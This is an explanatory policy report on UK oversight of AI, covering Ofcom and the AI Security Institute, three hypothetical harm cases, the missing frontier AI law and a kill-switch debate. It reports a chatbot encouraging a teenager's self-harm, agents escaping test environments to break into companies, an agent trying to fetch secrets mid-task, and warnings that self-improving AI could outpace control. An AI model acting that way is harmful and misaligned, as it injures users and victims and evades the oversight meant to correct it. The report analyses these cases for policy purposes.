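Sixty AI experts may be plenty for the problems Ofcom has to solve. A few good engineers could test whether a social network's chatbot blocks sexual images of real people. They would find it much harder to judge whether the underlying model could attack a company network, because that takes cyber ranges and human baselines like the Institute's. Ofcom could hire people who have done such work, but it would also have to build or borrow the equipment and data they need.

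The Institute's results are better evidence of its ability than its size is. It published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. It has also found major weaknesses in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. That record is impressive, but it doesn't prove that the Institute finds all the important weaknesses. In its July 2026 tests, its specialists took up to three days to notice that the agents they were testing were targeting real people.

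Extra staff would not have helped the Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, because Anthropic did not give it access. The two bodies can also share what they know. After the release of Mythos Preview, Ofcom worked with the Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre to brief organisations on what the model meant for cyber security. For such briefings, Ofcom needs enough expertise to understand the Institute's results and apply them to telecoms networks, which is much less work than producing them.

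## Who acts today when an AI system causes harm?

Britain has no single body responsible for all harm from AI, so who acts depends on the kind of harm and where it happens. Ofcom can act if the harm reaches people through a service that the Online Safety Act covers. In other cases, the police or the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, may have powers to act. The AI Security Institute can test the model and advise its developer. The table applies this to three invented cases that are fairly close to real events.

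| | Chatbot encourages self-harm | Agent breaks into a company | Model could help make a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who learns of it** | Family or friends; Ofcom through complaints and research | The company attacked, or the developer | The developer; the Institute if it has access |
| **Who can investigate** | Ofcom, if the Act covers the service; the ICO on personal data | The police; the ICO on personal data | The Institute, with the developer's consent |
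| **Who can order a change** | Ofcom, if it finds a breach; the ICO on personal data | A court; the ICO on personal data | Nobody with a power designed for this |
| **Who can punish** | Ofcom and the ICO, within the same limits | A court, if prosecutors prove a crime; the ICO on personal data | Nobody, unless someone commits a separate crime |

### A companion chatbot that encourages self-harm

Suppose a 15-year-old spends weeks talking to a companion chatbot, and it starts encouraging her to hurt herself. Her family will probably find out first, from the messages on her phone. The company may have stored the whole conversation without anyone there having read it.

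Ofcom might hear about the case from the family, a charity or the press, but it is also looking for this kind of behaviour itself. Ofcom's *Research on AI chatbot, social media and video sharing platforms* (2026) describes a plan to test several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and Talkie, with invented users, some aged 13 to 17 and others adults. The researchers follow a fixed protocol and record how each chatbot responds and what safety features it has. Comparing the two age groups should show whether a product treats children differently. Ofcom expects to finish by the end of 2026 and publish soon afterwards.

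Ofcom's power to help the girl depends on whether the Act covers the product. If another user created the character, Ofcom can investigate, order changes and impose a fine. If the product is a standalone chatbot without search, Ofcom has no such powers over the self-harm content, even if it affects many teenagers.

General assistants are harder to classify under the Online Safety Act. The American teenager Adam Raine died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT, and the Institute has cited his case in calling for more research and safeguards. If the same thing happened in Britain, Ofcom might first have to decide whether the Act's search duties covered the conversation.

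If a child dies, a coroner may investigate. The coroner can establish how the child died and warn of future deaths, but cannot fine the company. Ofcom can help the investigation by demanding information from companies. Its *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2024, updated December 2025) covers this power and "data preservation notices", which are meant to stop a company from deleting material that an investigation may need. These powers seem to apply only to services under the Online Safety Act, so a family whose child used an AI companion outside the Act would get the least help.

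The ICO can investigate some chatbots that Ofcom can't. William Malcolm, one of its executive directors, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the ICO's remit covers any part of the AI supply chain that processes personal data. A teenager's confessions to a companion chatbot are personal data, so the ICO could ask whether the company had used them to train a model or to keep her talking. It can order a company to change how it handles data, and it can issue fines. Malcolm said it would soon also be able to compel witnesses and require technical reports. But data protection law only indirectly addresses chatbots that give dangerous advice, because a company could handle the teenager's data properly and still harm her.

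The police could look for a person behind the character, because encouraging serious self-harm is a crime. If the model produced the words by itself, prosecutors would face the usual problem of proving intent. The Institute could test the model and suggest fixes to the developer, but it has no role in the girl's case.

### An agent that breaks into a British company

In the second case, a developer is testing an AI agent on a mock computer network. The agent gets out onto the internet and breaks into a real company in Leeds. The incidents at OpenAI and the Institute in July 2026 make this easy to imagine.

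Security staff at the company in Leeds may notice the intrusion without knowing that an AI agent caused it. The developer has the records that would explain the attack, but may not check them in time. British law does not yet require AI developers in general to report such incidents, though there are proposals to change that. The first legal duty may fall on the victim, because the company normally has 72 hours to tell the ICO if the agent reached personal data.

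The company could get help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on cyber-attacks. The police would handle any criminal investigation, most likely under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. A person commits the Act's basic offence only if they meant to gain access and knew they had no permission. An engineer who set up an ordinary test and did not expect the agent to leave it has probably not committed it. A related offence covers recklessness about damage, but the person must still have known that the act was unauthorised.

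Ofcom would have no role if the victim were an ordinary company. If the victim were a telecoms provider, Ofcom's powers would apply to that provider. Ofcom's *Further findings from our latest look at the nation's connectivity* (2026) explains that providers have a legal duty to reduce the risks to their networks, including the growing risks from AI. Ofcom could therefore investigate a phone company for letting the agent in, but would have no authority over the developer that lost control of it. The duty on providers is reasonable because a phone network has to withstand attackers of every kind, but it doesn't address the source of the attack.

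If the developer did not stop the test voluntarily, the victim could ask a court for an order against it, or sue for its losses. Either would be slow and expensive against a company based abroad. The ICO might also be able to act if the agent had copied personal data back to the developer. The new National Agentic Security Unit should eventually be the obvious body to investigate, but it is not clear whether the unit will have any power over developers.

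### An unreleased model that could help make a biological weapon

In the third case, nobody has been harmed yet. The Institute has tested a new model with its filters switched off and found that it reliably helps with a difficult step in making a biological weapon. The developer wants to release the model next month.

Only the developer and the Institute know about the result. The Institute can warn ministers and the security services, who can put pressure on the company.

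Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom did not have powers "into that upstream layer", meaning the models themselves. At the same hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, which can also do great good and great damage, and said nobody would dream of doing without a medicines regulator. She asked whether any of the three regulators present could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. The Equality and Human Rights Commission said it could not. Malcolm of the ICO said companies have to consult it about some high-risk uses of personal data, but that it has "no veto as such". The transcript records no answer from Ofcom, but the Online Safety Act does not give it an approval power either.

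Criminal law would not help much. Making a biological weapon is a serious crime, but building a model that might help somebody else make one is not obviously a crime in itself. Ministers might be able to use export controls or emergency legislation, though Parliament designed neither for this purpose. In practice, the developer would probably make the final decision.

This is the most worrying of the three gaps because the possible harm is by far the largest and the state may know about it in advance. The evidence is also the hardest to judge. A test can show that a model explains a step correctly, but an attacker would still need materials and practical skill. Any body with the power to block the release would have to decide how much evidence was enough.

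### Harms that both bodies study

Ofcom and the AI Security Institute both work on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but at different stages. In November 2026 Ofcom strengthened its rules on such material, which apply to the sites and apps where people share images (*Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026). The Institute's criminal misuse team can study how offenders use the models that produce the images. If somebody adapts a model specifically to create abuse images, the police can use the new criminal offence. This arrangement leaves fewer gaps than most because a body is responsible at each stage.

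Deepfakes involve more overlap. Ofcom (2026) describes two discussion papers on them in its strategic approach to AI. The first sorts harmful deepfakes into those that demean, defraud or disinform, and lists a dozen ways of countering them. For example, search engines could rank sites that host deepfakes lower in their results, and AI developers could filter what their models produce. For the second paper, Ofcom's engineers tested how far they could remove common watermarks, which mark an image as AI-generated.

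Ofcom can turn some of this research into rules. It used the work on deepfakes in its draft code on fraudulent advertising, and on 26 November it proposed that services should have 48 hours after a report to remove intimate images shared without consent. But Ofcom, like the Institute, can't impose a filter on a developer that has no duties under the Act. It writes only that it hopes developers will "bear our findings in mind" as they improve their safeguards.

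Ofcom's powers are weaker still on persuasion. The Institute's research found that chatbots can change people's political opinions and give them a good deal of inaccurate information, according to a news summary, *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals*. Breeze told MPs and peers that Parliament had deliberately left misinformation that is legal out of the Online Safety Act, except where it falls within the Act's list of harms to children. Ofcom can deal with foreign interference, which is a crime, but only if there are reasonable grounds to connect the content to a foreign state or somebody acting for one. Breeze did not know of any other UK body that regulates legal misinformation, but he said some companies act on it anyway because European Union law covers it.

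### Surveys of emotional reliance

The two bodies' research overlaps most on emotional reliance on chatbots. Each has surveyed about 2,000 adults, and Ofcom has also surveyed a similar number of children. Ofcom published its results on 24 November 2026 with a discussion paper, *Artificial Intimacy*, about how the design of AI companions can make a conversation feel like a relationship.

| | Ofcom, children | Ofcom, adults | AI Security Institute |
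|---|---|---|---|
| **Sample** | 2,004 in the UK aged 8 to 17, and their parents | 2,081 in Great Britain | 2,028 in the UK |
| **When** | August to September 2026 | August to September 2026 | Published in late 2025 |
| **Overall use** | 81% had used a chatbot in the last six months | 64% had used a chatbot in the last six months | A third had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction |
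| **More detail** | 9% of users wanted company or someone to talk to | 8% of users wanted help with mental health or wellbeing | Nearly 10% of people did so weekly, and 4% daily |

The Institute reported much more emotional use than Ofcom, but the two measured it differently. Ofcom's smaller percentages are shares of chatbot users, and each covers one narrow purpose, while the Institute combined several purposes and included voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. Half of the adult chatbot users in Ofcom's survey had used a chatbot for some kind of advice or for someone to talk to, which is about 32% of all the adults surveyed. This is very close to the Institute's figure of a third, but partly by coincidence, because Ofcom's figure includes medical advice.

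In Ofcom's survey, half of the adults who had talked to an AI character felt emotionally connected to it. Only 12% of adult users, about 160 people, had talked to one, so the true share who felt connected could easily be eight percentage points higher or lower. About one in seven of this group, or only about 22 people, sometimes forgot that the character was not a real person. About 4% of all the adults in the survey felt connected to an AI character.

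Ofcom's results for children are more directly useful for the first case. Among children who used chatbots, 48% went to them for advice or for someone to talk to, and 35% of users aged 13 to 17 had role-played with one. 68% of parents thought their child used chatbots much like a search engine. A child can do both, so these parents were not necessarily wrong, but some may not know about the more personal conversations. This is a problem if families are expected to notice first when something goes wrong.

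The Institute also looked for signs of dependence on a Reddit forum about CharacterAI, a popular service for talking to invented characters. It found that users posted about symptoms resembling withdrawal, such as anxiety, whenever the service stopped working. These posts are more vivid than survey answers, but they come from people keen enough to join a forum, so they do not show how common such feelings are among ordinary users.

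Neither body's research shows that chatbots make people lonelier or more dependent. Ofcom reports that the longer adults engage with a chatbot, the more likely they are to see it as humanlike, but people who already see it that way may choose to spend more time with it. In the Institute's survey, nearly six in ten emotional uses involved general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. If that is still true, rules aimed only at companion apps would not cover most emotional use.

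### How the two bodies work together

Breeze told the human rights committee that Ofcom and the Institute had a direct relationship, which was strongest between Ofcom's online safety staff and the Institute's "societal harms unit". He found the contact very helpful because Ofcom lacks powers over models. The Institute also talks regularly with the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which Ofcom, the ICO and the competition and financial regulators coordinate their work.

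In the best-documented example of this cooperation, Ofcom wrote to communications providers about Claude Mythos Preview in coordination with the Institute and the NCSC. Ofcom also works with both bodies to follow the development of technical standards, and says it has a continuing "knowledge exchange" with the Institute on AI safety. Most of this work involves sharing expertise. There is no public example of the Institute testing a chatbot for an Ofcom investigation.

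No memorandum of understanding between Ofcom and the Institute appears to be public, although an unpublished one may exist. Ofcom's strategy does not mention staff secondments or joint tests with the Institute. Both bodies have made formal agreements with Australian organisations. The UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* announced the Institute's agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026. It is expected to include staff exchanges, according to Hunton's *UK and Australia Announce Memorandum of Understanding on AI Security* (2026). Ofcom has signed an agreement with Australia's online safety regulator, as Biometric Update's *Big Brother Watch turned an age check into a social media exodus* reports.

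Ofcom and the Institute have no published agreement like the one between Ofcom and the ICO. Under the ICO's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Information Commissioner and Ofcom* (2026), the two regulators meet regularly and consult each other on anything with significant implications for the other. Each has named a person to manage the relationship, and they review the agreement every two years. The memorandum is not legally binding, and public bodies can cooperate without one. But a published agreement between Ofcom and the Institute would let MPs check whether the Institute is supposed to tell Ofcom when it finds, for example, that a popular chatbot encourages self-harm.

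### Legal limits on sharing information

Even with a formal agreement, the law would still limit what Ofcom can share. Section 393 of the *Communications Act 2003* covers information about a particular business that Ofcom has obtained with its legal powers, including those in the Online Safety Act. Ofcom generally can't disclose this information without the business's consent while it is still operating. Breaking this rule is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

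One of the exceptions lets Ofcom disclose information to assist its own work, which probably allows the Institute to help it. If a company had given Ofcom the tests of its chatbot's filters, Ofcom could presumably show them to the Institute's specialists and ask whether the filters were effective.

Ofcom would find it harder to share the same tests just to help the Institute's research. Another exception lets Ofcom disclose information to help certain people, including government ministers, carry out their functions under a list of Acts. The Institute is part of a minister's department, but its research is not a function under any of those Acts. Ministers could add to the list of functions by order if both Houses of Parliament approved. Parliament has already extended the exceptions to coroners, which is why Ofcom can pass on what it learns about a child's death.

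Under a separate rule, section 116 in *OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services* (2024), Ofcom needs an intelligence service's consent to disclose information that comes from or relates to that service. The *Online Safety Act 2023* counts GCHQ as an intelligence service, so the rule should cover material from the NCSC. It applies only to information Ofcom holds for online safety purposes, and would probably not have affected the briefing on Mythos Preview. It would matter more if the NCSC warned Ofcom that terrorists were using a particular chatbot and Ofcom wanted the Institute to test it.

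These restrictions apply to what Ofcom discloses. The Institute has a different reason for caution, because developers might stop giving it access if it passed bad results to a regulator that could fine them. Ofcom could avoid this problem by demanding the Institute's findings from the developer, but only if the findings were relevant to a duty under the Online Safety Act.

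## Why does the UK still have no frontier AI law?

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. As of early December 2026, the UK has no frontier AI law, meaning an Act that places safety duties on those developers, and the government has not introduced a bill for one in Parliament. Ministers have never openly dropped the idea, but they postponed the bill and then planned a bigger one. Since then, they have gained a power over chatbots and introduced a cyber security bill, which Parliament has not yet passed.

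### From a manifesto promise to a lapsed plan

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's planned laws, made a vaguer commitment to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The government's list of bills included none on AI.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a bill would follow in 2025. The bill would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the Institute into an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. The plan was modest because the leading developers were already letting the Institute test their models. A law would have mattered most if one of them later stopped allowing tests, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

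The bill did not appear in 2025. The Guardian reported in February that ministers had delayed it, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported that they wanted a "comprehensive" bill, which would also cover copyright and would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. Copyright had just caused a long fight over a separate data bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says the issue dominated that bill's "ping-pong" stage, when the Commons and the Lords send a bill back and forth until they agree. Adding copyright meant that a safety bill about a few developers would also concern musicians, publishers and film studios across the country.

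By May 2026 there was still no bill. According to Westminster Brief, when the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked in the Commons where it was, Kanishka Narayan replied that the government had delivered 75% of its AI opportunities action plan, a plan for growth. When another MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, Narayan pointed to the Institute, the new power over chatbots and the rules that apply "at the point of use", meaning rules for whoever deploys AI in a particular field.

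He went a little further in August, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. ITPro's *Reports* quotes him as telling Reuters that if regulation seemed the right way to keep the public safe, "of course, we will look at it". He did not say what would meet that condition. On 18 September The Guardian reported that the government's work on compulsory pre-release testing had lapsed. Seventeen days earlier, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without the Institute's tests, so the work lapsed as the case for a legal right of access was getting stronger.

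| Date | Government's position | Role for the Institute | Role for Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **July 2024** | Binding rules for developers of the most powerful models | Not stated | Not stated |
| **November 2024** | A short bill in 2025 | Tests backed by law, and more independence | None reported |
| **June 2025** | A larger bill in a later session | Still the likely tester | None reported |
| **August 2026** | Voluntary tests, with a law if they prove inadequate | Early access by agreement | One of several existing regulators of how people use AI |
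| **September 2026** | Work on compulsory testing reported to have lapsed | Early access by agreement | None reported |

In August, IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* listed Ofcom, the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority as the bodies that ministers rely on in place of a dedicated AI law. Ofcom seems to have had no part in any version of the planned bill.

### How good are the reasons for delay?

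Economic growth is the reason ministers have given most openly. They want Britain to be Europe's leading destination for AI investment, and they argue that regulating AI according to how it is used leaves room for innovation. GlobalCapital's editorial *The UK needs better AI governance* says Starmer's government supported research and data centres and avoided an AI bill because new rules might have stifled AI's momentum.

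This is a better argument against broad rules on the use of AI than against a law for a handful of developers, which would place no duties on a bank or hospital that wanted to use a chatbot. GlobalCapital also complains that the lack of legislation is bad for business, because a company has to ask a regulator for an opinion case by case when the rules are unclear. That is true, but a frontier AI law wouldn't settle most of those questions.

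Developers might also respond to a British law by releasing their models later in Britain. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. In the European Union, which has an AI Act, the figure was 11%. The gap is only four percentage points, and the AI Act may not have caused all of it. British users already face most of these delayed or withheld releases without a frontier AI law, so the figures suggest that passing one would add fairly few.

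Relations with the United States probably did more to stop the bill. Most of the companies it would bind are American, and the Trump administration might well have treated it as an attack on them. Britain also has little to bargain with. Liam Byrne pointed out on 8 July 2026, in evidence for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), that the US had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks. Narayan answered with a plan to gain leverage over time. Britain would first secure enough foreign chips, then buy from more suppliers and build its own technology in a few chosen areas. He did not include a frontier language model among them because he did not want to spend "a huge amount of public money" on developing one. So for years to come, British ministers will be making rules for models that they also need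 foreign companies to supply.

A related worry is that a law would lead companies to withdraw the access to models they voluntarily give the Institute. In August Narayan called Britain's early access "really, really unique" and said only the US shared it. A minister who values access that highly has a reason not to upset the companies that grant it. But Britain had no frontier AI law in September 2026, and the Institute still missed out on early access to a model. Going without a law did not protect that access, though it may have made it easier to repair relations afterwards.

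The speed of change also makes ministers cautious, as Narayan implied when talking of finding the right "mechanism and lever". A bill written in late 2024 would have predated the agents that caused so much trouble in 2026, and might have set duties that no longer fitted the risks. Parliament usually handles this problem by putting general duties in an Act and letting ministers fill in the details by regulation, so the pace of AI development justifies a flexible law rather than no law.

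Turnover of ministers explains part of the delay. Kyle left the technology department in September 2025, and his successor, Liz Kendall, lost her post when Burnham, the new Prime Minister, abolished the department in July 2026. Burnham took office without much enthusiasm for AI, and later told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. But Narayan has worked on AI under both Prime Ministers since September 2025, so turnover does not explain why the plan lapsed during that time.

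Disagreement inside government may be a simpler explanation. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Kyle's short bill had answered both questions, but ministers reopened them when they widened it.

### Why ministers moved faster on chatbots

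Ofcom first contacted X about Grok's fake nude images on 5 January 2026. By 29 April, ministers had a new power to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots.

Ministers already had an Act to extend, a regulator to enforce it and a bill in Parliament they could amend. They didn't have to decide what counted as harm, because the power concerned content and conduct that were already criminal. Voters could also easily picture the scandal's victims, and hardly anyone wanted to defend the product.

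A frontier AI law would need much more preparation. Parliament would have to define which models it covers, decide how much danger to allow and choose a body to enforce it. For most of the period since 2024, ministers were also asked to prevent harm that researchers expected but few people had experienced. That changed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But few people outside the industry had heard of the company, and there was still no obvious Act to amend.

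Ministers quickly obtained a power over chatbots, but have not yet used it to place a duty on any company. They could have asked Parliament for a similar power over frontier developers and settled the details later. In October 2026 they began to do something like this for AI agents, through a cyber security bill.

### The minister's speech of 12 October 2026

Narayan opened his speech at Imperial College London with the factory inspectors of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The first four inspectors were responsible for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that government needs institutions with deep expertise as well as new laws.

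He is right about expertise, but the comparison is awkward for a government that relies on voluntary tests. An Act of Parliament gave the factory inspectors the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent, while the Institute has the experts but no such right.

Narayan made one firm-sounding promise on legislation in the speech, "We will legislate wherever necessary", then said that the government would not look to law alone. He told developers to listen to their own scientists and not to release a system whose risks they could not control, but announced no penalty for developers who ignored this advice. He wanted the Institute to help shape international technical standards, and it was to publish a first list of priorities that afternoon. On new social harms, he said he was working closely with Lisa Nandy, whose department now covers most of Ofcom's field.

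The measures announced that day were similarly tentative. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) summarises them as plans to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, work on how to respond when autonomous agents cause an incident, and look at how organisations could report near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had objected that the package put no obligation on developers, complained to ITPro that ministers would only "consider", "explore" or "look at" each measure. Even incident reporting, which she called the most modest of them, might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services.

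### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would do

The government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025, before the AI incidents of 2026. The UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* page explains that the Bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require operators of essential services such as power, water and hospitals to protect their computer systems. The NCSC's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill policy statement* lists the main additions as data centres, critical suppliers and managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT). Organisations covered by the Bill would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

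Britain has no single regulator for these rules, and the Bill would not create one. Each sector would keep its own regulator, and the ICO, which already covers some digital services, would take on managed service providers. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) lists clauses on charging fees, demanding information and imposing fines, so the regulators would be better equipped.

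The Bill as introduced would make Ofcom and the technology secretary joint regulators of data centres, though another minister has to take on the technology secretary's role now that DSIT has been abolished. Developers train and run their models in data centres, so this would bring Ofcom physically closer to frontier AI than the Online Safety Act does. But Ofcom's task would be to make sure that operators can withstand attacks and keep their services running. If a developer rented a British data centre to train a dangerous model, Ofcom could inspect the site's security but would have no say over the model.

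The Bill's treatment of AI has grown in stages. In early September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that the government had broadened the test for when an organisation must report an incident. Separately, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

Some peers wanted to go further. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones wrote an amendment that would have given ministers a "kill switch". Mondaq (2026) reports that the proposals would have let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system as a last resort, in cases such as a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure or human life. The Cabinet Office rejected the idea, saying that the UK could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking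 access at home would not stop people from developing or misusing a system elsewhere.

The Cabinet Office's objection is reasonable for models that run abroad or that anyone can download, but weaker for a system in a British data centre, which somebody in Britain can switch off. The TechRadar article, by an executive at a software company, makes the more practical criticism that a general shutdown could do more damage than the incident, because large organisations run thousands of connected models and services. The executive would prefer organisations to know exactly what each agent can reach and to be able to cut off that access alone. Organisations could do this without a ministerial power, but only if they prepare for it, and the kill switch was meant for cases where such preparation had failed.

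On 19 October, a week after Narayan's speech, the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from happening again. Ministers would set out the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

Commentators disagree about how much power this gives the state. Smith, who opposes the clause, argues that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. The Bill could cover AI developers indirectly, because a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model.

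The clause looks much weaker in a later *Cyber security* article by Miller, an executive at the company HelmGuard, written after MPs debated the Bill in late November. In his account, the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the Labour MP Dame Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

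The government's stated purpose is closer to Miller's account, but Smith's fear has some basis. The clause leaves so much to later regulations that it could turn out to be narrow or broad, and the minister, who couldn't give an example of its use, has not settled which. If Smith's reading is right, the amendment partly answers Polo's objection, because developers could face legal demands. They currently have no clear duty to report anything. If an agent escaped from a developer's test and seriously attacked a British hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack within 24 hours, but the developer, which would know far more about the cause, might not have to report it at all.

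The Bill also leaves reporting voluntary for near misses in which nothing is lost. Miller says one of his company's own agents tried to fetch secrets from its live systems, 50 to 100 steps into a task, before the defences stopped it. He considers such cases the best early warning available. His company works with AI agents and may benefit from more attention to them, but the argument is sound, because a regulator that hears only about successful attacks learns about each weakness too late.

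### Burnham's evidence of 30 November 2026

Burnham first appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons' specialist committees, on 30 November. He brought a letter signed by the Institute's two directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the government published the same day.

The letter is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable systems without human involvement. Companies already use AI to develop their next models, and the directors wrote that the fully automated version "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also saw no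 reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* also reports a warning that signs of self-improvement may appear only once the process has begun. If so, a government that waits for clear evidence may legislate too late.

In response, Burnham called for international agreement on four safeguards, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

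- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

He wants the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt these as a "Manchester Compact". The Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami, and will offer its expertise to other countries. At home, Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The committee could help with one of the reasons the UK still has no law, which is that responsibility for AI is spread over several departments.

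Burnham did not announce a frontier AI law, at least in Downing Street's account or the main press reports. The only legislation Downing Street promised was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with one more amendment. The week before, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, had suffered a cyber-attack that Burnham believed was "enabled using AI tools". The government will now commit to reviewing whether its own services should come under the Bill's rules. Downing Street's account also points to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and strengthening defences, but does not mention Ofcom.

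Burnham's second and third safeguards call for developers everywhere to report incidents and accept independent checks, but British law requires neither. His government is still only asking developers to cooperate, and has "offered" companies the Institute's help with evaluations. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, argued in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the UK shouldn't need the developers' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

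There is a fair case for starting with an international agreement through the G20. Its members include both the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, and a British Act could never reach all of them. But the G20 cannot enforce its agreements, so each country would still need its own law to bind developers. Britain would also be in a better position to persuade other countries if it had already passed one.

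Burnham accepted that waiting for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027 would be too late. The government plans to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December 2026, but that concerns defence against attacks more than the duties of developers. The government will soon have to be more explicit about legislation. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called for a new AI regulator. The government normally replies to Commons committees within two months, so its answer is due in January 2027.

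## Should the AI Security Institute become a regulator?

The AI Security Institute would test models better if it had a legal right to see them, but the case for also letting it punish their developers is weaker. Campaigners and politicians often fail to distinguish these two changes from each other, or from the much smaller step of establishing the Institute in an Act of Parliament. All three would need legislation, and each would give the Institute different functions.

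### What a frontier AI law has to do

A frontier AI law would have to share out seven functions:

- setting limits, or deciding which risks from a model are unacceptable
- compelling access, so that a developer has to provide a model for testing, with its filters off if necessary
- testing what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold
- checking developers' claims, which includes going through test results and safety plans that the developer produced itself
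- receiving reports of incidents, and perhaps of near misses
- ordering a halt to a model's training, release or use
- punishing developers that break the rules

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's AI safety framework, eight of which match one or more of these functions. The other two, redress for victims and protection for whistleblowers, are more a matter for the courts and employment law. The committee did not list testing as a gap, presumably because the Institute already does it.

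The Institute tests models with the developer's consent and gives ministers evidence they could use to set limits. It has no legal power to do the rest of a regulator's work.

### Three degrees of legal change

Putting the Institute on a statutory footing means setting out its existence and purpose in an Act of Parliament. Ministers could then not close it or change its job on their own, and the Act could protect its director from dismissal over unwelcome findings. But a statutory body can still depend entirely on persuasion. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, academia and civil society, gives the example of the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data. The Guardian is legally independent of the health department but has no regulatory powers, which belong to the ICO.

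A power to compel access would go further, letting the Institute demand a model before its release, much as Ofcom can demand information from a social network. Refusals would have to carry a penalty, or developers could ignore the demands. Parliament could let a court or another regulator impose the penalty, so the Institute would not have to issue fines itself. The Institute would still have no say over whether a developer released its model.

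An Institute with enforcement powers could order a developer to stop, fine it, and require it to report incidents and prove its safety claims. It would probably still not set the most important limits. According to the Society for Computers and Law, the committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, because ministers answer to Parliament.

| Function | Statutory footing only | With power to compel access | As enforcer |
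|---|---|---|---|
| **Setting limits** | Advises ministers | Advises ministers | Could write detailed rules; ministers set the main limits |
| **Compelling access** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Testing** | By consent | By right | By right |
| **Checking developers' claims** | By consent | Partly, through its own tests | Yes, with legal consequences |
| **Receiving incident reports** | Voluntary reports | Voluntary reports | Compulsory reports |
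| **Ordering a halt** | No | No | Yes |
| **Punishing breaches** | No | No; a court or another body punishes refusals | Yes |

An Act could also combine the functions differently, for example by sending compulsory incident reports to the Institute without letting it fine anyone.

### Who has supported which change

Giving the Institute enforcement powers has never had much support in government. DSIT ruled it out in the Institute's founding paper in November 2023. A year later, ministers were planning to put the Institute on a statutory footing and introduce binding tests, but they do not seem to have wanted it to punish developers.

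The Tony Blair Institute supported the statutory footing in September 2024 but firmly opposed making the Institute a regulator, though it thought the UK might eventually need a new one. In 2025 ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligent AI, proposed giving the Institute the full set of powers. In mid-2026 Oliver Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* for a new regulator, separate from the Institute, to enforce the safety promises developers had already made. The Commons committee also chose a separate regulator in November.

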